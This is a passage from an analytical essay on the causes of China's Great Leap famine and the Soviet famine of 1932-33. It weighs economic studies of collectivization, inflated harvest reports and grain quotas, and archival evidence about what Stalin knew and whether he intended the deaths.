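The weather estimate is weak because it depends partly on memory. An and colleagues avoided the official index of crop damage because officials had reason to blame storms and drought for the effects of policy. They relied instead on local experts, who rated each year's weather from "very good" to "very bad" four decades later, using records where they could find them. Memories of the famine may have led these experts to rate the weather as worse than it was. But other evidence also indicates that weather was a secondary cause. Liu and Wen, in *Revisiting the Causes of China's Great Leap Famine after 50 Years*, report that natural disasters affected 13.7 million hectares in 1959, fewer than the 15.2 million affected in 1956, when there was no famine.

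A smaller harvest doesn't by itself explain who died. Lin and Yang insist that the fall in output and the famine need separate explanations, since people can starve after a normal harvest if they lose their claim to food. Chinese city residents had a legal right to a grain ration, while villagers got what remained after procurement. In Sichuan, Liu and Wen point out, the death rate more than doubled in 1958, although the grain available per person in the countryside had risen from 212 to 236 kilograms. Even if officials overstated that year's harvest by 6 per cent, as An and colleagues estimate they did nationally, villagers would have had about as much grain as the year before.

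Liu and Wen blame the communal kitchens, which served free meals in autumn and used up food that families would have saved for spring. The kitchens depended on the same false belief about farming, since free meals made sense only if the country had solved its food problem. But if Liu and Wen are right, some of the deaths came from how quickly people ate the harvest and not from its size, and the model of the planner omits such deaths.

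### Why collectives grew less

The model assumes that collectivization lowers productivity. The economist Justin Yifu Lin offered a reason in 1990, and again later with Yang. In a team of a hundred households that shares its income equally, a household that grows an extra 100 kilograms of grain gets only one of them. Each member therefore has a reason to let others do the work. Lin argued that voluntary collectives can overcome this problem because the hardest workers can leave. If they do, the collective breaks up and everyone loses its benefits, so even lazy members have a reason to work. When the government made membership compulsory in the autumn of 1958, this threat disappeared and people stopped working hard.

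Productivity figures fit Lin's account. Chinese farmers' output from a given amount of land, labour and other inputs fell suddenly in 1959 and stayed low throughout the commune period. Lin also uses this pattern to reject the rival explanation that the communes were too big. The government soon went back to small production teams, but productivity did not return to its earlier level.

The main objection is that many peasants could not leave their collectives before 1958 either, so losing the right to leave that year could hardly have caused output to collapse suddenly. In the survey by An and colleagues, 60 per cent of provinces had abolished the right by 1957, compared with 64 per cent from 1959 to 1961. In a simpler version of their equation, abolishing the right was associated with a 6.3 per cent fall in output. Once they allowed for hunger and for labour sent to make steel, the estimate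 shrank to under 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. They caution that their figures begin after collectivization was under way and end before it was undone, so they may understate the full harm it did.

Lin's theory is also disputed on theoretical grounds. The economist W. Bentley MacLeod argued that making it harder to leave can improve work, because a member who can shirk and then leave has little to lose. Liu and Wen observe that peasants regained the right to leave only in the early 1980s, two decades after the famine ended. Lin's theory may therefore help explain why collective farms did badly for so long, but it does not explain why so many people starved in those particular years.

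The return to household farming gives some idea of how wrong the original belief was. Lin and Yang cite estimates that it raised productivity by 20 or 32 per cent after 1978. Changes in farm prices may account for some of the gain, but planners had expected a large gain from collectivizing farms.

Collectivization also led peasants to kill animals that the farms needed. Peasants who joined a collective had to hand over their oxen for a low price, paid in instalments that might never arrive, so many killed the animals first and kept the meat and hides. *25. What was the Great Leap Forward?* reports a 2017 estimate by the economists Shuo Chen and Xiaohuan Lan that almost 10 million draught animals died this way before the Great Leap. Their loss left farmers with less power for ploughing and no reserve of food when the famine came.

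An and colleagues attribute only 2.6 per cent of the fall in output to the loss of animals and other farm capital. But they measured the fall from 1957, when peasants had already killed many of the animals, so their figure excludes the earlier losses.

The planners had misjudged how people would respond to losing their property, and experience could have corrected them. Soviet peasants had slaughtered their livestock in the same way when Stalin collectivized their farms. Deng Zihui, China's vice premier for agriculture, also reported to Premier Zhou Enlai that peasants were selling and killing animals in large numbers. Pei Yiran quotes this report in *四千萬餓殍*, a Chinese-language essay on the famine, and adds that most of the large animals the collectives did receive died of poor care.

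### Correcting the belief and keeping the impatience

An and colleagues conclude that their planner could have avoided the disaster with reliable information about the farms, although they agree with the economist Friedrich Hayek that no central planner can get such information. In their simulations, however, the famine depends on the planner's values as well as his mistaken beliefs. He wants to industrialize quickly, and the number *β* measures how much future harm he will accept to do so.

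In another simulation, the economists removed the mistaken expectation of a 40 per cent rise and instead made the planner less patient, cutting *β* by a tenth for one year. Farm productivity still fell by 5 per cent. The planner again moved workers into industry and took more grain from those who stayed, and the harvest again reached its lowest point the following year. When the economists combined false optimism and impatience, the effects were much stronger than with either alone.

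This is very close to the correction test, since it shows what an impatient planner does without the grand illusion about collective farms. He still harms the farmers, though less. But the economists chose the 40 per cent and the tenth as illustrations, not measurements, so the simulations cannot show whether the illusion or the impatience mattered more in China. The model also cannot be used to divide the deaths between the two, because its farmers only grow weaker and never die.

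The model's long-run formula allows a cleaner test, in which farm productivity does not change, the planner knows this, and his patience drops permanently from 0.9 to 0.81. In the long run, each farm worker eats about 23 per cent less than before and grows about 12 per cent less grain. The state also collects slightly less from each worker, so industry shrinks a little too. The planner has still made no mistake by his own standards, because he wanted more industrial output in the early years and got it, and better information would not change his mind.

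Besides being more or less patient, the planner in the model values only industrial output. Even if he is very patient, he feeds the farmers only because strong farmers grow more grain. If he also valued the farmers' lives, he would leave them a reserve in case his forecast was wrong. The economists assumed that he cares only about industry and did not find this aim in Mao's papers. Their figures fit such a planner, but they would also fit one who cared about peasants and badly overestimated the harvest.

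An accurate belief about farm output would probably still have made a large difference in China. An and colleagues note that the rush to industrialize would not have looked feasible without the expected leap in farming. Removing 38 million people from the fields makes little sense to a leader who knows that the remaining workers cannot feed the cities, however little he cares about the villages. When the government understood how bad the harvests were, it sent tens of millions of people back to the land. Mao's impatience might well have caused hunger without the false belief, but it is hard to see how it could have led him to divert labour on the scale of 1958.

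### Collective farms as a way to control grain

Collectivization, discussed so far as a means of growing more food, also made grain easier for the state to take. A state that buys from more than a hundred million households has to find out what each one has grown and persuade or force each one to sell. After 1958 the Chinese state could instead deal with 26,500 communes, whose officials controlled the harvest before any family received its share. If the leaders wanted collectives for this reason, they might have gone ahead even if they had known the true yields.

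The order of events gives this view some support. In October 1953, before most peasants had joined cooperatives, the Party decided to ban private trade in grain and make the state the only buyer. Yang Jisheng, in *大躍進中的糧食問題*, a Chinese-language article on grain in the Great Leap, argues that the state left peasants too little to eat even then. It wanted to feed growing cities and trade farm produce abroad for machines, but it could not do both and still let the peasants eat their fill.

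Song Yongyi goes further in *糧食戰爭* ("Grain War"), arguing that collectivization was essentially a way to take grain directly from peasants who had resisted the monopoly. He describes peasants leaving cooperatives, seizing grain and in some places taking up arms, and quotes Mao's 1957 remark that the grain problem was a war.

Mao's 1955 speech suggests that he wanted both larger harvests and more control. He complained of the state's growing need for "commodity grain", meaning grain that leaves the farm. A government can get more of it by raising harvests or by leaving farmers less. Mao probably expected collectives to raise harvests, since the promises about machinery would otherwise be odd. But collectives also allowed him to leave farmers less, so he had a reason to keep them even if the promised harvests never came.

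After the famine, the government kept collective farming for two decades, although it closed the communal kitchens and made the working units much smaller. According to Liu and Wen, productivity never returned to its pre-1958 level. The leaders may not have noticed, since total output eventually grew with more workers and much more fertilizer. They could certainly see how much grain the state collected, which was between 37 and 53 million tonnes each year from 1963 to 1977, compared with 46 million in 1957.

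## How false harvest figures led to starvation

A smaller harvest left Chinese villages with less grain, and state procurement determined how much of it they could keep. Procurement depended on the harvests that officials reported, and during the Great Leap Forward they reported enormous amounts of grain that did not exist. The leaders in Beijing believed much of what they read, so a false belief again helped to kill people. Unlike the mistakes about sparrows and collective farms, this belief came from people who mostly knew it was false.

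### From a commune's report to hunger

In an invented example, a commune harvests 300 kilograms of grain per person. It needs 220 kilograms per person to feed everyone until the next harvest and to sow the next crop. The state takes 25 per cent of the harvest that the commune's officials report. If they report honestly, the state takes 75 kilograms and leaves 225, slightly more than the commune needs. If they report 450 kilograms, the state takes 112.5 and leaves 187.5. The commune is then 32.5 kilograms short per person, and must either go hungry before the next harvest or eat its seed and grow less the following year.

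The state's collectors think they have taken a quarter of the crop, but they have taken three-eighths. A much smaller lie would also cause a shortage, because even an honest report would leave the commune only 5 kilograms per person to spare. Any report above 320 kilograms per person, about 7 per cent more than the true harvest, leaves it with too little.

The central government set a grain quota for each province at the start of the year. The provincial Party secretary divided it among prefectures, each prefecture divided its share among counties, and communes delivered the grain after the autumn harvest. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a rule change that made exaggeration more dangerous. Officials had calculated a normal yield for each piece of land from past harvests, and kept both that yield and the quota fixed from 1955 to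 1957. In 1958 they began to base quotas on the harvest they expected that year, so an official who forecast a huge crop was also promising the state a share of it.

In June 1958, village officials in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, which set off a competition to claim higher yields. People called the record claims "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice yield of about 450 tonnes per hectare, or 45 kilograms of grain per square metre.

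Whole provinces exaggerated too. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that reported their 1958 harvests to Beijing, and all of them overstated. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4 per cent. Sichuan reported twice what it had grown, and Shandong about four times. If the invented commune exaggerated at Jilin's rate, each person would be left with 215 kilograms. At Sichuan's rate, each would be left with 150, and at Shandong's, the quota would be larger than the entire harvest.

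The government's leaders did not take the reports at face value, so they did not set quotas that high. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. Statisticians later put it at 200 million.

### Why the most productive areas suffered more

Even when nobody lies about the harvest, a quota can exceed what villagers can spare if officials set it in advance and the harvest then fails. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that this caused a large share of the deaths. It estimates that after procurement, villages kept enough of the 1959 harvest to provide 2,329 calories per person per day. People needed an average of 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy growth in children, and 804 to survive.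 If the average villager had nearly three times the food needed to survive, so many people could have starved only because some villages had far less than others.

The "three times" figure depends on a very low threshold of 804 calories a day. At the economists' conversion rate, that is about 82 kilograms of grain a year, while Bramall puts subsistence at about 200 kilograms, including some seed and animal feed. Li and Yang, who did not count grain that the state sold back to villages, estimated a lower average of 2,063 calories. Even that exceeds the amount Meng and colleagues give for heavy labour, so their point about unequal shares does not depend on the lower threshold.

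The economists compared provinces to find out where people had starved. Because they could not trust the reported harvests, they estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land and rural population, based on how these had related to harvests in years outside the Great Leap. In ordinary years, a province's death rate was unrelated to how much grain it grew per person. During the famine, provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates. If one province was one standard deviation more productive than another, its mortality rose by about half a standard deviation more.

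Officials might have falsified the death records as well, so the economists also used the 1990 census. They counted the survivors born in each year in 511 rural counties to gauge how severe the famine had been. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born during the famine, even compared with other counties in the same province. Fewer births also lower this count, but hunger reduces births too.

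One would expect people to starve first where the land is poor. Meng and colleagues explain the reverse by how the state calculated quotas. It estimated the harvest, set aside a basic amount of food for the villagers, and took the rest:

*grain taken = expected harvest − planned food*

It could not easily change that amount after the harvest, so the villagers kept:

*food left = planned food − (expected harvest − actual harvest)*

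Every kilogram missing from the expected harvest therefore came out of the villagers' food. The government often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the economists assume that planners took the harvest from two years earlier and added two years of growth at the recent average rate. This method works tolerably while harvests keep rising but gives a dangerously high figure when they suddenly fall.

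The economists illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170. The state takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B to feed the city, leaving A with 144 and B with 141. One year, both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tonnes. The state takes the same amounts, so A keeps 94 tonnes and B keeps 107. People in A go hungry even though A has the better land and the country has grown 336 tonnes, when it needs only 300.

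To estimate how many people died this way, Meng and colleagues measured how provincial death rates rose with the gap between expected and actual harvests. They then calculated what the death rates would have been with no gap. The difference was 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths, depending on which other influences they allowed for.

The economists call this calculation crude, with good reason. Taking less grain from the villages would have left less for the cities, but they lacked the data to include this. Their 19 provinces also leave out Sichuan, where more people died than in any other province.

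### Rigid quotas or false reports

In a preliminary draft of their study, Fan and colleagues conclude that the government could adjust procurement quotas when it knew about a bad harvest, but that in 1959 and 1960 it did not know. They show that from 1954 to 1962 a province with a poor harvest usually delivered less grain, except in those two years. After the Yangtze flooded in 1954, for example, the state reduced procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in grain from elsewhere.

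The comparison with floods is of limited help because an official can safely report a flood, which everyone can see and nobody can blame on him. Reporting that the Party's own policy has ruined the harvest is much riskier.

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared how much grain Beijing ordered each province to send away with how much provincial officials chose to sell back to villages that had run short. By 1959, provinces with worse famine were selling more grain back to their villages, but Beijing did not start taking less from those provinces until 1961. The economists infer that provincial officials knew how bad the famine was and that the central government did not.

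Fan and colleagues have quite strong evidence about the provincial officials, who would hardly have sent extra grain to the hungriest villages by accident. Their evidence about Beijing is weaker, because it depends on the assumption that Mao would have reduced deliveries if he had known of the famine. They reason that peasants were the Party's main supporters and that mass death threatened his own position, but historians disagree about whether he would have acted. The figures would be the same if leaders had known of the famine and kept taking grain.

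Meng and colleagues point out that false reports and fixed quotas could also have made each other worse. Inflated reports raised the expected harvest, and fixed quotas then kept the state from correcting the mistake when the actual harvest came in. If officials had set quotas after weighing the crop, they would have avoided the problem, even if the spring reports were exaggerated.

Fixing quotas in advance also had a sensible purpose, which was to discourage local officials from hiding grain. They had long tended to do this because a low report left more for their villages or for themselves. Newspapers in the late 1950s listed under-reporting among "ten evils". An official had less to gain by lying if the quota did not depend on that year's report, but the same rule made it harder to help villages whose harvest had failed.

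### Officials who wanted promotion

Officials had reasons to exaggerate the harvest, even though doing so gave away food that people in their own districts needed. Mao promoted enthusiasts such as Ke Qingshi to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, while several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts. Once neighbouring counties claimed to have doubled their harvests, an official who reported honestly looked incompetent or disloyal.

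In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) tried to measure the effect of ambition. Provincial leaders generally belonged to the Party's Central Committee, either as full members or as lower-ranking alternates. Alternates could hope for full membership, which brought much greater privileges and power, but full members had less to strive for because their next step was the Politburo, which few ever reached. If ambition led officials to take too much grain, alternates should have taken more from their provinces than full members did.

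Kung and Chen found that the share of grain taken in excess was about 3 per cent higher in provinces run by alternate members of the Central Committee than in those run by full members, and the death rate was about 1.1 per thousand higher. They calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. If so, many people died because officials wanted promotion, whatever those officials believed about communism.

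These numbers may well be wrong. The *American Political Science Review*, which published the study, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023) listing possible errors in how the authors described their models and calculated their measures. The editors think these errors may make the core findings unreliable. The authors told them that the original data were no longer available, so nobody can simply repeat the calculation.

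Kung (2014) returned to the question in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, this time comparing procurement under leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members of the Party's Central Committee. These leaders should have been mostly alike except in their chance of promotion. The difference in procurement between them was three times the average difference between all alternates and all full members.

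This comparison is better in principle, but China had only about two dozen provinces, and few of their leaders can have ranked close to the line. The finding supports the idea that ambition caused deaths, but it does not make 16.83 per cent a reliable figure. That share also overlaps with the 32 to 43 per cent that Meng and colleagues attribute to rigid quotas.

### Neighbouring counties in Sichuan

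Both explanations place most of the responsibility above the county level, in the national quota system or the careers of provincial leaders. Bramall's study of Sichuan is the main evidence that lower officials mattered more. He reasoned that if decisions from above determined who died, deaths should have been highest in counties that grew a surplus and lay close to railways or rivers, where the state could most easily collect grain. Deaths should not have followed this pattern if local cadres decided how harshly to carry out their orders.

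He tested this with 84 counties. Both grain output and good transport appeared to raise mortality, but neither had a statistically significant effect without five poor counties on the Himalayan plateau, where people grew little grain and the government did not set up communes until the 1970s.

Death rates differed widely among the counties around Chengdu, the provincial capital, even though they had similar land, similar weather and the same new railway. In Pi county, 175 people in every thousand died in 1960, while in nearby Shuangliu the death rate never exceeded 37 per thousand. Mao had visited Pi in March 1958, and its cadres founded the first commune in Sichuan that August. By 1959 they were delivering 135 million kilograms of grain, over half the harvest, compared with 48 million in 1956. Mao also visited neighbouring Guan county in March 1958, but its cadres raised deliveries only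 from 37 million kilograms in 1957 to 50 million in 1959, and the death rate there peaked at 50 per thousand.

In Yingjing county, farther west, Party secretaries sent so many farmers to make steel that much of the 1958 crop stayed in the fields. In 1959 the harvest fell by about half, while procurement rose from 4 to 10 million kilograms, or 80 per cent of the crop. In 1960 the county delivered 11 million kilograms from a harvest of 9 million. These are gross figures, so the state may have returned some of the grain, but the death rate exceeded 100 per thousand in both 1959 and 1960.

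Bramall makes a good case that local cadres had choices, since some kept deaths low under the same provincial leadership. But he goes further than his evidence when he concludes that local cadres mattered more than the Party's leaders. "Random" here means only that output and location did not explain the differences. The test had 79 counties left and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Meng and colleagues studied more counties, though none in Sichuan, and did find a pattern within provinces.

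Deaths rose in almost every county in central and eastern Sichuan, and the conduct of local cadres cannot explain why all these counties faced famine at once. In each year from 1957 to 1961, the province's leader, Li Jingquan, sent out more grain than any other province exported. Rural Sichuan kept only 133 kilograms of grain per person in 1959. Bramall calculates that even if Li had taken no larger a share than in 1957, the countryside would have kept only 155 kilograms per person, still well short of subsistence. By showing restraint, cadres could determine which villages went hungry and how badly, but the province did not have enough grain left for every village to eat normally.

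### Counting the Soviet harvest

Soviet harvest figures could be too high even when nobody had falsified them. From 1933, inspectors estimated the crop by measuring the grain still standing in sample plots. This estimate, known as the "biological yield", was too high because it included grain that later fell to the ground, rotted in stacks or disappeared during threshing and transport. The error left farms with less food, because the grain fees they owed to the state's tractor stations depended on the estimated yield. The method suited a government that suspected peasants of hiding grain, because inspectors didn't have to rely on what farms said was in their barns.

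The government introduced this method too late to affect the official figure for the 1932 harvest, which preceded the worst months of the famine. But historians dispute that figure, 69.9 million tonnes, for much the same reason. The historian Mark Tauger argued that it rested on estimates made before farmers had brought in the crop. He used the farms' own year-end reports to calculate a harvest of about 50 million tonnes. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote a history of the famine, put the harvest at between 55 and 60 million. Tauger's figure may be too low, because fewer than half of the collective farms had sent in reports, and those that did had reason to understate their grain.

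The state collected about 18.5 million tonnes from this harvest, a little over a quarter of the official total but 37 per cent of Tauger's estimate. If the official figure was right, the country had grown enough, and people starved because the state took grain from the wrong places or refused to give it back. If Tauger was right, there was a severe shortage, and feeding everyone would have required larger reserves or imports.

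A small harvest does not by itself excuse Stalin, because he might have known the official figure was too high and demanded the grain anyway.

### Could a more intelligent leader have seen through the figures?

China's leaders seem to have sincerely believed in a huge harvest, at least in 1958, since they went on to cut the area sown with grain. In 1957, Mao had warned the Party not to repeat what he called Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government. If he had known that the harvest was about half of what Tan told him, he would have had a strong reason to lower the quotas, even if he cared only about keeping peasants loyal and fit to work. By the correction test, then, this false belief probably caused many deaths early in the famine.

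The correction test applies differently to the local officials who lied, because they had seen the grain and had no false belief about the harvest to correct. Some may have trusted the government to send food if the village ran out, as it had before, and knowing that it would not might have changed what they did. Others knew that people would go hungry but put their own safety or promotion first. More intelligence would not have made these officials honest, and might have helped them judge how large a lie they could get away with.

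Mao wanted bigger harvests and rewarded the officials who claimed them, but he had no reliable way to check their claims. He probably did not mean to encourage false reports, since they misled him too. Rewarding unchecked claims was partly a mistake about how ambitious and frightened people behave, and a wiser leader might have avoided it. But Mao also wanted enthusiasm and punished doubt, and a leader who does that will get inflated figures even if he understands statistics well.

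It was easy to doubt that a square metre of land could produce 45 kilograms of rice. Mao had grown up on a farm, and Tan's report shows that the leaders knew officials were exaggerating. But they did not know by how much, and they could not have worked it out by reasoning alone. Halving every provincial report would have given the correct figure for Sichuan, twice the real harvest for Shandong, and little more than half the real harvest for Jilin.

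Fan and colleagues discuss an economic model by Canice Prendergast that leads to a similar conclusion. In the model, a worker tells his supervisor what the supervisor already thinks, because the worker's pay depends on the supervisor's opinion of him. A rational supervisor expects this and allows for it, so he is not misled on average, but he still doesn't learn what the worker knows. The model suggests that a more rational leader during the Great Leap could have avoided believing that the harvest had doubled, but still would not have known which counties were starving.

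Some people challenged the figures at the time. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticized the exaggeration at the Lushan meeting in July 1959, before the state collected that autumn's grain. Other leaders replied that if harvests had fallen, officials must have failed to enforce collective farming properly. Mao dismissed Peng. Local officials were frightened and kept reporting high yields.

Better figures also existed. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, had advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true numbers in case Beijing asked for them. A leader who doubted the reports could have demanded those numbers or had the grain weighed in a sample of communes. He would have learned more from either than from any amount of reasoning about the official reports, if the people doing the weighing believed he would not punish them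 for a low figure.

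## What leaders did when they learned of the famines

False harvest figures excuse a leader only while he does not know that people are starving. Once he finds out, he has reason to doubt the figures, and he can take less grain or send some back without knowing where they went wrong. The disclosure test compares when he found out with what he did afterwards. It works best for Stalin, because historians can read many of his letters and secret orders now that the Soviet archives have opened. It works less well for Mao and poorly for Pol Pot.

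### What Stalin knew by the end of 1932

The Soviet secret police, then called the OGPU, reported hunger every spring from 1928. *Food Shortages, Hunger, and Famines in the USSR, 1928-33* (Werth, 2016) describes reports of people eating food substitutes, swelling up and dying in regions from Belarus to Siberia. About 200,000 people starved to death in Ukraine between the spring of 1929 and the summer of 1932. They were roughly one in twenty of the famine's eventual victims there, so most of the victims were still alive that summer.

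Several people tried to warn the Soviet leadership in 1932. Hryhory Petrovsky, Ukraine's head of state, proposed in February that the government seek foreign help, as Ellman (2007) notes in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*. In *A letter of April 9, 1932* (1932), a visitor to collective farms around Novosibirsk told Sergo Ordzhonikidze, a close friend of Stalin's, that he had seen famine and a huge shortage of seed everywhere he went. Ordzhonikidze may not have passed this on, but Petrovsky and other Ukrainian leaders wrote directly to Stalin and to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the Soviet government, on 10 June. Liber (2016) writes in *Total Wars and the Making of Modern Ukraine, 1914–1954* that Ukrainian officials warned that the coming harvest would be smaller than the last and that the famine would get worse in the autumn.

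Stalin had accepted by then that there was a famine. On 18 June he wrote to Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, another of his closest associates, that several fertile districts of Ukraine were in a state of "ruin and famine". He thought the previous harvest had been reasonably good. He blamed local officials for dividing the grain quota mechanically among districts and villages without looking at what each farm could spare, but he did not blame the size of the quota. He therefore knew about the famine at least six months before its deadliest period.

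More evidence arrived over the following months. Penner (1998) describes a letter that workers in Belarus sent to the newspaper *Pravda* and the Party's Central Committee. The workers wrote that starving Ukrainians were wandering their streets, and said they could not remember a time when "Belarus had fed Ukraine". In December Stalin circulated police interrogations from Orekhov, a Ukrainian district that had fallen behind on its deliveries. *Famine in Ukraine*, a collection of translated Soviet documents, includes a farm chairman's testimony from this file that the district's Party secretary had privately called the quota unrealistic. Stalin wanted the secretary and his colleagues to get five to ten years in prison, rather than treating the testimony as evidence about the quota. The same witness said that another farm had won a reduction it did not need, so Stalin also had some reason to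 distrust pleas for lower quotas.

When a Ukrainian Party official asked for help for the starving, Stalin accused him of making up "a fable about famine". The official told this story decades later, when Stalin's successors were encouraging such stories, so the wording may not be exact. If he remembered it correctly, Stalin was refusing to hear from others about a famine he had himself told Molotov and Kaganovich about.

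### Smaller quotas and closed roads

The Soviet government reduced the amount of grain it took. *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2006) traces the cuts from May 1932, when the government lowered its targets for the coming harvest and let collective farms sell produce on open markets. The national target fell in stages from 23.5 to 19.6 million tonnes. The Politburo lowered the quota for Ukraine's peasants in August, October and January, from 5.83 to 3.77 million tonnes. They delivered 3.53 million, 45 per cent less than the year before. Between February and July 1933, the Politburo also made 35 secret decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus.

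These cuts are hard to reconcile with a plan to starve as many peasants as possible. They are weaker evidence of how much Stalin cared, since a government loses nothing by cancelling a demand for grain that does not exist. Exports are better evidence because the government had that grain and could have kept it. It had planned to export 6.2 million tonnes from the 1932 harvest and exported 1.8 million, down from 4.8 million the year before. Ellman calculates that the 1.8 million tonnes could have fed more than five million people for a year, at about a third of a tonne each. The figure covers July 1932 to June 1933, so some of this grain would have left before the worst months, but Stalin had written of famine before July 1932.

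The government was also trying to build up a grain reserve in case of war with Japan. As late as 9 December 1932, the Politburo planned to have 3.7 million tonnes in store by the following July. It ended up with 2 million at most, less than two months of the country's supply. Davies and Wheatcroft take the missed target as a sign that the shortage was real, not staged by Stalin. They are probably right about the shortage, but the plan also shows that the Politburo still hoped to add to its stores that winter while villages went hungry.

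Other decisions made the famine worse. In August 1932 Stalin pushed through a decree that set the death penalty for stealing grain from collective farms. Courts and police passed more than 200,000 sentences under it in 1932 and 1933, apparently including more than 11,000 death sentences, though they did not carry out all of these. In December the Ukrainian government blacklisted six villages for failing to deliver their grain. It removed all goods from their shops, banned trade there and called in their debts.

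Then the government stopped hungry peasants from leaving. On 22 January 1933, the Party leadership told regional officials in its *Directive of the Central Committee on preventing the mass departure* (1933) that peasants were leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a grain region in the North Caucasus, "for bread". The archive copy is in Stalin's handwriting. The next day, the *Directive in Connection With Mass Departure* (1933) ordered railway stations to stop selling peasants tickets out of Ukraine unless they had a certificate from the local authorities. By 20 March the police had caught 225,000 people and sent 87 per cent of them home. Ellman estimates that the ban may have caused 150,000 deaths, a figure he calls crude.

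Stalin also hid the famine. When American reporters wrote about conditions in the Kuban, he demanded in *I.V. Stalin's note to L.M. Kaganovich and V.M. Molotov* (1933) to know who had let them go there, ordered an end to such trips, and complained that the country already had too many spies. Because his government denied the famine, it could hardly ask other countries for food. Ellman estimates that aid and purchases from abroad could have brought in half a million tonnes of grain and saved 1.5 million lives. He considers the tonnage modest because grain was cheap on the world market in 1932.

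### Sholokhov's letters and Stalin's reply

On 4 April 1933, the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about his own district on the river Don. *From the correspondence between M.A.Sholokhov and I.V. Stalin* (1933) contains the letter and the reply. Officials there had turned 1,090 families out of their homes in winter for failing to deliver grain, and had forbidden neighbours to take them in. One woman carried her baby from house to house all night, and by morning the child had frozen to death in her arms. Sholokhov wrote that officials had collected 593 tonnes of grain by beating people, setting fire to their kerosene-soaked clothes, sitting them on hot stoves and staging mock executions. He insisted that these methods were approved across the whole region and were not the excesses of a few men.

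Stalin answered on 6 May that he had already sent the food Sholokhov had asked for, and he promised to investigate and to punish those responsible. He did not dispute the facts, but he complained that Sholokhov saw only one side. He said the district's "respected grain growers" had been waging a "quiet" war against the Soviet government by withholding bread from workers and the army.

The reply is useful for the disclosure test because it leaves little doubt that Stalin knew what was happening. He had read a detailed account of hungry families and tortured farmers, and he believed it enough to send grain, but he still held the farmers responsible. He gave one district food because a famous writer had asked for it, while millions of people elsewhere had no one like him to write to Stalin for them.

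### Error or knowing starvation

Davies and Wheatcroft argue that Stalin caused the famine through bad policy and responded late, but did not set out to starve anyone. He had believed collective farms would make peasants richer as well as feed the towns, and until 1931 he would have dismissed any talk of mass hunger as enemy propaganda. In their most secret letters to him, Molotov and Kaganovich treated starvation as an evil to reduce. The police criticized local officials for taking peasants' last food. On 15 March 1933 Stanislav Kosior, Ukraine's Party leader, urgently asked Stalin for grain, and three days later the Politburo allocated some. Davies and Wheatcroft doubt that anyone could have carried out a policy of starvation if neither Kosior nor the police knew of it.

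They accuse Stalin of "a crime of omission" for failing to seek grain abroad, and say that he cared more about industrialization than about whether peasants lived. They also cite a letter that Robert Conquest sent them in 2003. Conquest's book on the famine had done most to spread the view that Stalin planned it, but in the letter he wrote that Stalin had not inflicted it on purpose. He added that Stalin could have prevented the famine once it was imminent, but had put other Soviet interests first.

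Ellman thinks that Stalin did want some peasants to starve. In his reply to Sholokhov, Stalin accused the farmers of *voina na izmor*, which Ellman translates as "a war by starvation". In *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine* (2005), Ellman suggested that this was an "accusation in a mirror", a propaganda technique in which people accuse their enemies of what they are doing themselves. Stalin later blamed the Nazis for his own massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn.

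Stalin's letter is the weakest part of Ellman's case. The Russian phrase that Ellman reads as a reference to starvation can also mean a war of attrition, and another translation renders it that way. Ellman's argument is much weaker if Stalin did not mention starvation. Davies and Wheatcroft add that Stalin wrote the letter when the famine had already reached its peak. A leader looking for someone to blame would write the same thing whether or not he had planned the deaths.

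Ellman's second argument is that starvation was a cheaper way than deportation to get rid of supposed enemies. Early in 1933 the leadership discussed deporting three million people, soon cut this to two million, and by July had settled on 550,000. The police had estimated that moving two million would cost 1.4 billion rubles. Davies and Wheatcroft think that the leaders abandoned the plan because regional officials could not take so many people and because earlier deportations had ended in disaster, notably at Nazino, a Siberian river island where thousands of deportees died. Ellman points out that the main report on Nazino dates from August, three months after the Politburo had ended mass deportations. He is right about the dates, but they only rule out a rival explanation and do not show that anyone in the leadership ever compared the cost of deporting peasants with the cost of letting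 them starve.

Ellman's third argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on Stalin having had a hidden plan. In an English murder case of 1985, the House of Lords told juries to ask whether death was a natural consequence of what the defendant chose to do, and whether he foresaw it as one. If both answers are yes, they may infer that he intended it. Ellman applies these questions to the decisions to export grain and to send fleeing peasants back to starving villages. To acquit Stalin, one would have to believe that he did not foresee that people would die, even though he ruled a peasant country with a long history of famine.

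Much of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "intend". Davies and Wheatcroft look for evidence that Stalin wanted people dead, while in Ellman's third argument it is enough that he knew they would die and went ahead. This looser standard is more useful for asking what better reasoning could have changed. A ruler who exports grain to pay for machinery, knowing that people will starve, already knows the fact that might have stopped him. He might be glad if they survived, but he has decided that the machinery matters more.

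The two sides also agree on much. Ellman accepts that Stalin did not intend a famine when he began collectivization, that ignorance of farming played a large part, and that two good harvests would have prevented it almost everywhere. He thinks Stalin may have deliberately starved only a very small share of those who died. Davies and Wheatcroft doubt that anyone could count these victims, since Stalin might have refused a region grain because he feared for the towns, because he thought the peasants were hiding food, or because he wanted them to die. Kuromiya (2008), in *The Soviet Famine of 1932–1933 Reconsidered*, found too little evidence to conclude that Stalin caused the famine in order to kill millions.

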